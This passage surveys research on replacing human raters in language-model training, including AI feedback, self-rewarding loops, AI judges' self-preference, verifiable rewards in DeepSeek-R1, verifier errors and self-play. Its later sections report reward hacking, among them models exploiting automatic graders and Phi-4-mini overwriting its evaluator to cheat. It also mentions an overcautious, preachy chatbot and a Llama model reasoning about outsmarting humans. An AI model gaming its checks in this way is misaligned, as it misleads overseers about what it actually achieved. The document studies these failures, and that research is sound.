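Bai and colleagues changed the fine-tuning stage as well as the source of the labels, so their results do not isolate the effect of replacing raters. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained small PaLM 2 models on three tasks, using either existing human comparisons or comparisons by a much larger PaLM 2 model. The baseline had only supervised fine-tuning.

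| Task and measure | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts: preferred to baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, but the difference in harmlessness was. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and correcting for length lowered the two summary win rates to 61% and 59%. The harmlessness evaluators judged only whether an answer was harmful, so they would have counted a useless refusal as a success.

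Every number in that table comes from human raters, three of whom independently rated each of roughly 6,000 answers. If they had refused, Google could still have used AI feedback to improve its models on these tasks, but it would have had a much poorer idea of how good the models were.

The large model agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while an earlier study found 73–77% agreement between human annotators. This comparison favors the AI because Lee and colleagues used only pairs on which the human annotator had felt confident. Agreement with people may also be a poor measure of how useful the labels are. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences between summaries less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79%), but people liked the resulting summaries equally well.

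The size of the AI rater mattered a great deal. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels only 63% of the time. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, it chose the summary in the same position as before in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest model. To reduce this bias, Lee and colleagues had the model rate each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

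Even so, a small model could improve itself. In one test on helpful dialogue, the rater and the model being trained started as exactly the same network, and the rater scored each answer directly from 1 to 10. People preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

### One model as both writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of self-training over several rounds in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They reasoned that human raters would eventually hold models back, since a superhuman model would need superhuman feedback.

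They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging. For the judging examples, a model wrote the assessments, and the researchers kept those that ranked answers as human annotators had. Each round then went as follows:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five, three times over, and averages the scores.
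4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, and training makes the best more likely and the worst less likely.

The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, 9.9% of the time after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of self-training and 20.4% after two. The model's own judgments of answers also improved slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7% agreement with human rankings. Some of the improvement in GPT-4's ratings may be due to longer answers, because their average length more than doubled. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model was mainly making better use of its existing knowledge. They expected the gains to level off.

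Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the method for four rounds on a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model's win rate rose from 6.0% before self-training to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds. Most of this gain remained after correcting for length. On a harder test, the score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and fell to 8.8 in the fourth, a drop within the margin of error.

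Meanwhile, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. This matters because of how DPO works. Each update is proportional to

(direction that makes the chosen answer likelier) − (direction that makes the rejected answer likelier)

As the model improves, its worst answer becomes more like its best, and the two terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues restored the contrast by taking most rejected answers from the original, weaker model and some chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained one. With about the same computation, the win rate reached 29.4%. So at least part of the slowdown was an engineering problem, which they fixed without collecting more human ratings.

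*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, warns that a judge that stops improving also stops providing useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. It describes a remedy in which the model also grades its own judgements and trains on those grades. This adds another layer of AI judgement. GPT-4 or GPT-4o also did most of the final grading in the self-rewarding experiments. Yuan and colleagues checked their results with human raters, but the raters were the researchers themselves, voting on 50 prompts.

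### How AI raters compare with people now

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. More recent studies often find that an AI judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot answers showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour. The AI agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Correcting for the roughly 54% agreement expected by chance gives kappas of 0.71 and 0.76. The gap was smaller in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which used a harder task, classifying what became of a model's claim after a user disagreed with it. Kappa was 0.52 between AI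 and human and 0.54 between two humans.

But a kappa near 0.5 is not high, and matching people who often disagree is a weak test. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examines a specialised task in labelling evaluative language and concludes that neither the human nor the machine labels were reliable enough to train a classifier.

Expert disagreement is even harder to handle. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support. Their agreement was high on whether a reply soothed the user (0.80) but low on whether it endorsed the user's view (0.40). The AI judges scored 0.63 to 0.72 against the average of the two experts, but averaging hides the cases where the experts differed. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that such disagreement is often a real difference of interpretation rather than a mistake. Research reviewed in *LLMs Capture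 Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds that language models generally struggle to predict where people will disagree. An AI rater may therefore replace a range of opinion with a single view, and a high average agreement score would not reveal this.

AI raters also favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers calculated

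self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other models rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is 2. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, including models whose answers the others ranked among the worst. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. Revealing the models' names reduced it very slightly, so name recognition alone does not explain it.

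This measure compares one AI judge with seven others, so it can't detect a bias that all eight share. A preference for long answers may be one such bias. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still earned high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

Using judges from several companies should reduce self-preference, but adding a second judge from the same model family may not help much. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models tended to favour one another's output.

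The effect of a judge's self-preference on training depends on where the answers come from. In a self-rewarding loop, the model judges only its own answers, so it cannot favour them over another model's, but it can still favour the ones most typical of itself. Ansari and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges rate predictable text higher than people do. The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) is an extreme case, because its reward is just the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Such a loop could make a model more consistent, but it would provide no way to detect habits that people dislike.

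### Sending only the hard cases to people

If AI raters are right most of the time, developers can save human effort for the cases the raters get wrong. But it is hard to find those cases without first asking people about every case. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding them.

GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the researchers then subtract the reward of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it chose. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern. If the chosen answer has a reward of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.9, the gap is −0.7, and the label is suspect. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next group to people to label. It adds four copies of each human label to the training data, drops many of the doubtful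 AI labels, trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of a dialogue dataset, which is still roughly 9,700 judgements. It rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with labels for 7% of a dataset of summaries, or roughly 6,500 judgements. When they ran the loop with no human labels, five rounds raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset.

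They then used each set of labels to train a chatbot and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each chatbot with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning.

| Source of the labels | Dialogue: win rate | Summaries: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

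The second and third rows differ because Xu and colleagues used human labels from existing datasets instead of hiring new raters. They trained a reward model on all of these labels and reversed the ones that conflicted with its predictions, 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They then used the corrected labels as the "human" answers throughout. Producing the standard behind the 6–7% figure therefore required the full set of human labels, and a project starting without existing labels might need more human labeling than that figure suggests.

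The original human labels did only slightly better than GPT-4o's, which fits the near-tie that Lee and colleagues found. So AI labels can replace an ordinary set of crowd ratings with little loss of quality. But the loop without people failed, which suggests that a model with only a rough idea of what a particular group of people wants does not learn more about it from its own judgments.

Each label from the remaining human raters has more influence, because it counts four times and is used where the AI is weakest. But the raters do not choose the cases, and they see little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

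### From thousands of ratings to one document

A constitution moves influence from the people who rate answers to the people who write the principles. Bai and colleagues regard this as a gain for human oversight. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, which is too many for anyone to read and summarize, whereas people can read 16 principles, object to one and propose another. Bai and colleagues also point out that a developer always chooses some principles, even if those principles stay hidden. On this reading, the method concentrates human control where people can see it and takes little away from raters, who were mostly applying a company's instructions already.

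On the less favourable reading, people give instructions, a model interprets them, and people check a sample of the results. The sentence about a wise and friendly person contains so little information that the feedback model has to fill in the rest from its pretraining, and two models could interpret it differently. A model's written explanations do not settle how it interpreted a principle either. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the revisions that followed were usually less harmful.

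Replacing human raters also means that fewer people read the model's answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. With too much training, their own chatbot became preachy and added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, but they could do this only because somebody had read the replies and recognised the problem.

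Both readings fit Anthropic's present constitution for Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, a practice that developed directly from the AI comparisons of 2022. Anthropic also tells Claude in the document to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other priorities, including being helpful. Because the constitution is public, outsiders can hold the company to it, which they could not do with a private file of ratings.

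People outside Anthropic can read its constitution but cannot change it. Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles fairly ad hoc, and recommended that a wider group of stakeholders refine such principles and adapt them to the places where people use the model. Anthropic can invite comments from such a group, but it still decides what the text says and how to train on it. A constitution is therefore a point of control for the company that writes it, but mainly a published standard for everyone else, who must observe the model's behaviour to find out whether training has met that standard. Anthropic's crowd workers observe this behaviour, but they report to the company.

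## Experiments that replaced human ratings with automatic checks

When developers train a model with a constitution, an AI model still judges which of two answers is better. In mathematics and programming, they can often replace that judge with an automatic verifier, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known demonstration of RLVR in January 2025 with its R1-Zero model and published the work in *Nature* that September.

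### R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that had not yet been fine-tuned to answer questions. They skipped the usual human demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of solving problems would limit what the model could discover. They used a short prompt to tell the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own labels.

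The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the answer key or, for code, on how the program did on a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the labels. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

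In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. No person rated any of these roughly 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. DeepSeek estimates that this stage cost about $202,000 in chip rental, excluding pretraining.

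R1-Zero used no human ratings or demonstrations, but it still depended on human writing through its pretraining. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of worked mathematics and code, and some answers by OpenAI's models that were on the web. Guo and colleagues credit this material with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

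### Eight answers to one question

R1-Zero's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. The model writes a group of answers, the verifier gives each one a reward, and the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.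 This is crude, since a wrong answer may contain nine good lines and one mistake. But good lines appear more often in correct answers, so over many groups of answers, training makes them more likely overall.

Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer answers are correct. Its advantage is +2.65 if it is the only correct answer in eight and +0.38 if seven are correct.

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. In either case, the model learns nothing from the question. If the model gets a question right once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 answers will include both correct and wrong ones only about 15% of the time, so very hard questions mostly waste computation.

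Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, typically needs a second network about the size of the model to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward across a group of answers to the same question. Neither algorithm requires a person once the questions and the verifier exist.

### What people added to make R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English in a single line of thought. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, the version intended for users, DeepSeek started again from the same base model and involved people at several points in training.

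Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more of it using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand of these examples and then applied RLVR. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned again on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning combined verifiers with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

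| Test | R1-Zero | After the conversational examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made R1 far better at doing what users ask and barely changed its final score in mathematics. Training on the conversational examples lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small size of that dataset. DeepSeek needed more RLVR to recover the loss. A reward for sticking to one language also slightly reduced performance in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable output. In these cases, following human preferences somewhat limited the model's ability, and DeepSeek judged the tradeoff worthwhile.

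DeepSeek's existing chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, supplied some of the preferences in place of human raters. It chose the better answer in the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

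### New abilities or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME could mean that it learned new ways to solve problems or that it became more reliable at using ways it already had. If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at using abilities it gained in pretraining, improvement will stall once the model uses them reliably, and further progress will need better training text or a stronger model to learn from.

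Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. For the group of eight answers with two correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

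They applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 2,000 competition-style problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the untrained model solved more problems when given 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model of the same size solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in many tries, while its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school-mathematics questions that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

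Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Learning from a stronger model's written reasoning widened that range. However, their experiment was small, with 450 steps on 2,000 problems compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, and they left open whether more training would change the result.

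NVIDIA's researchers tried training models for longer with a method called Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL). *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, a later NVIDIA paper, reports that ProRL expanded what models could solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance stagnated or even began to fall. The researchers then sampled more answers per question, which suits GRPO because a larger group is more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. For a question that a model solves once in a hundred tries, raising the group from 16 answers to 512 raises the chance of such a mix from 15% to over 99%.

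In 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can give a model new abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that algorithms of this family make no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that this is a problem for standard RLVR, since the questions that most require new reasoning give no signal. But it argues that a curriculum can get a model past its old limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new abilities out of smaller tasks that the model can already do.

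An invented example shows how that could work, and why the two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand tries, so even 256 attempts will usually fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem on 35% of single attempts. One could call this sharpening, because the base model could already do every step, or a new ability, because a problem that was practically out of reach now takes only a few attempts.

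In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find where in the answers the gain arose, they generated answers with the untrained model but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the combination scored 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

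Some of the effect came from the first word. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%. The later choices contributed more, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. A model can therefore keep most of the accuracy from RLVR while losing less variety.

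This supports the view that most of the skill was already in the base model, at least for small models on contest mathematics. It does not settle the dispute, which Zhang and colleagues still described as open in October 2026. The small number of changed tokens can make their effect look smaller than it was, because each one becomes part of the text that the untrained model continues, and the combined answers were almost twice as long as those of the untrained model alone.

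None of these experiments used human ratings, so the claim about ratings depends little on whether the gain was new ability or better use of old ability. Even if the models only became more reliable, that is very useful in practice, because a user without the answer key cannot tell which of 256 attempts is right.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on some of the evidence for RLVR. It reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu report that the same project found a gain of 24.6 points when incorrect answers were rewarded.

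Random rewards should have no effect on average, because the advantage is unrelated to the answer. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops a single batch from moving the model too far. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further push once it reaches 1.2%. A token with a probability of 90% would hit its limit at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never holds back its increases, though it can hold back its decreases. The model therefore drifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code that it does not run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in more than 90% afterwards, and for this model, answers with such code are more often correct. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which come from other developers, often gained nothing from spurious rewards.

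Other researchers suspect that the Qwen models memorized test problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model of similar size completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The scores before training may also be too low. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the Qwen mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Chandak and colleagues argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the improvement from showing the model a few worked examples.

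The input can matter even when the reward carries no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a model random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. The result was sharply different when they put an ordinary mathematics instruction before the tokens. They attribute this to the instruction drawing out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

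Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. The practical problem is that, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. This objection applies less to R1-Zero because it had a different base model and scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which postdates that model's training data.

If a model improves under random rewards, the improvement came from pretraining rather than from the verifier. It therefore came largely from text that people had already written and could no longer withdraw.

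### Proof checkers and software tests

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. Proof checkers remove that difficulty for proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used checker, a user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules, so a person can know that the proof establishes the theorem without following the argument.

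A proof checker can even replace an answer key. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the system translated a model's most common answer to each question into a formal statement and rewarded the answer only if the system could also prove the statement in Lean. Across three models, this worked about as well as training with the true answers. In one case, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56. Rewarding the most common answer with no outside check is much less reliable. On a full training set, even the most stable methods of this kind collapsed by about 1,000 steps.

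The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone writing a theorem about even numbers mistypes a condition so that no number satisfies it, a proof that every such number has some property will be trivial and valid, but it will prove nothing about even numbers. Such slips are common. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including some about empty statements and others about statements that were impossible to prove. The automatic translation in the Lean experiment was also imperfect, and about one in six of the answers that passed was wrong.

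In software, by contrast, programmers rarely have a complete formal statement of what a program should do, so they write tests that check some of its behaviour. R1's training included about 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each bug came with tests that the faulty code failed. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because large projects take a long time to test. R1 repaired 49.2% of the bugs in a standard set, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

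By 2026 automatic graders covered much longer tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps and a script checks the result. In tests of 13 leading models with such graders, the share of runs that exploited the grader ranged from zero to 22.3%. Gupta and Joshi found audits of these graders, but no published study of how the graders' flaws affect a model in training.

### When the check is wrong

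Verifiers for RLVR can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests in one popular benchmark eightyfold, the scores of some models fell by more than a fifth.

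If a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, right answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the difference between these two is what drives learning:

J = 1 − a − b

The verifier in Feng and colleagues' example kept 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, so its J, the difference between those rates, is 0.6. In theory, random mistakes slow learning when J is positive, stop it when J is zero and reverse it when J is negative. One team flipped the rewards on 40% of its questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Its Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the team flipped 30%.

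Verifier errors are far more dangerous when the model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment, researchers rigged a verifier to accept any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When the verifier accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not learn to include the word. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the model can find and repeat the errors.

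Real tests have similar flaws. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, an automated attacker allowed repeated tries found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Models trained on a logic benchmark that checked only their predicted labels learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the general rule. The worst cases involve access to the grader. When Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that evaluated it, it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

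Some flaws in automatic checks do little damage. Weak tests in another set of programming problems inflated the training reward by about eight points but made almost no difference to performance on separate problems, and the errors did not spread over 800 steps. Known flaws can also be cheap to fix. An automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But tests written to fix weak ones can reject correct solutions. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote for this purpose rejected a solution known to be correct.

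A verifier consistently judges whatever it measures. Fatigue and a confident tone do not affect it as they do human raters, but it will also keep rewarding a trick that a person reading a few answers would probably spot. These experiments do not need human ratings, but reading the outputs is still a useful check on the verifier.

### What people still supply, and whether they could withhold it

Guo and colleagues say the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. The questions and verifiers came mostly from people, although automatic methods have reduced the human contribution to both.

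| Input | Where it came from | What has reduced the need for people |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Exams, contests, bug reports | DeepSeek generated some logic puzzles by program |
| Answer keys | The same exams and contests | The Lean experiment nearly matched true answers |
| Tests for code | Contest organisers and programmers | DeepSeek had a model write tests |
| Confirmation that a formal statement says what was meant | People who know the subject | Automatic translation, with frequent errors |

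The step in the last row is the hardest to automate, because the kernel has no access to what somebody intended. A company could still train a model without this step, as the Lean experiment did, but it would know less about what the model had proved. The judgement is therefore valuable for control and for anyone who wants to rely on a theorem.

Refusing to supply verifiers, such as answer keys, would be harder than refusing to rate. A rating applies to the answers that the rater saw, but people can use an answer key to grade millions of answers from any number of models without its author knowing. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their model on a problem set that another team had compiled.

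Keeping the verifier private may not work either. Codeforces and AtCoder, two programming-contest sites, do not publish all their tests, but DeepSeek built a usable substitute. It collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate new tests. It then ran old correct submissions to throw out invalid tests, and old incorrect submissions to find the tests that caught mistakes.

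People who write new problems are in a somewhat better position, because developers keep needing harder ones. Once a model answers every question in a set correctly, every advantage is zero and the set no longer provides a training signal. If only a few specialists can write problems at the level needed, they will have more leverage than InstructGPT's contractors had. But they would have to act together to use it, and developers could still buy problems from someone else or have a model write them. R1's training used about 26,000 mathematics questions, so one mathematician withholding a single good problem would have very little effect.

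## Experiments in which models set their own tasks

A developer whose model can write its own problems depends much less on the specialists who write hard ones. In self-play, a model generates its own opponents or tasks and learns from the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used self-play in 2017 to learn Go, starting from random moves and without studying any human games. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Later that year, AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi.

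People had to supply only the rules of these games. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, with no errors for a program to exploit. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is. As it gets better at Go against itself, it also gets better at the game that people play.

In language, unlike in a game, no rulebook determines which questions are worth asking, most answers have no exact score, and a model may become very good at its own questions without getting better at anyone else's. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) adds that the aim with language models is general ability rather than skill at one game, and that self-play training at this scale is often unstable.

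### An interpreter as referee

*Absolute Zero* (2025) limits the tasks to short Python programs so that answers can be checked exactly. A single pretrained model proposes the tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter, the software that runs the code, supplies the right answers. The model may have to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Before a new program enters training, the interpreter runs it to check that it works, does nothing unsafe and gives the same output each time.

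The solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the proposer earns

proposer's reward = 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the proposer's reward is 0.875. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the reward is zero. Training therefore pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver can only just solve.

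*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists Absolute Zero's results on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average score rose from 41.9 to 46.9 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.9 to 52.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one, although all the training tasks were about code.

Some of that gain may come from how researchers score the untrained model. On a set of school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues report that the smaller model scored 72.6% before training and 89.3% after. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.8% for the same untrained model. Against that baseline, the gain from self-play would be only 1.5 percentage points. On some other tests, *R-Diverse* reports lower starting scores than Yu and colleagues do, so the discrepancy does not always make their gain look larger.

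Absolute Zero also reports a safety concern. A Llama model trained this way occasionally produced troubling reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. A stray passage is poor evidence of what a model would do. But the interpreter scores only the answer, so the reward did not discourage such reasoning, and it was found because somebody read the output.

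### Voting in place of an interpreter

An interpreter cannot mark an ordinary mathematics question written in words. R-Zero, another system from 2025, replaces it with a vote. Two copies of the same pretrained model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes a question, the Solver answers it several times, and the most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The Solver earns 1 for matching the label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

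Challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½| − penalty for repetition

With eight answers, a question on which four agree earns the maximum reward of 1 before the penalty, one on which six agree earns 0.5, and a unanimous one earns nothing. This trains the Challenger to write questions that split the vote. The most common answer, which serves as the label, is least reliable on such questions, so the labels get worse as the Challenger improves.

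*AERO* (2026) measured this decline in labels chosen by majority vote over five rounds of self-play with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. By the last round, only 35.06% of the labels were right, so a reward based on the vote would have favoured a wrong answer for nearly two questions in three. The paper attributes the decline to the questions becoming harder. Its own labelling method, in which the model tries to correct itself, stayed much more accurate than voting, but its accuracy also fell.

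Self-made labels can become more accurate with training, as they did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), even as the model moved on to harder questions. However, that system began with some labelled data and used existing questions instead of inventing them. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds with the same settings added little or lowered the score.

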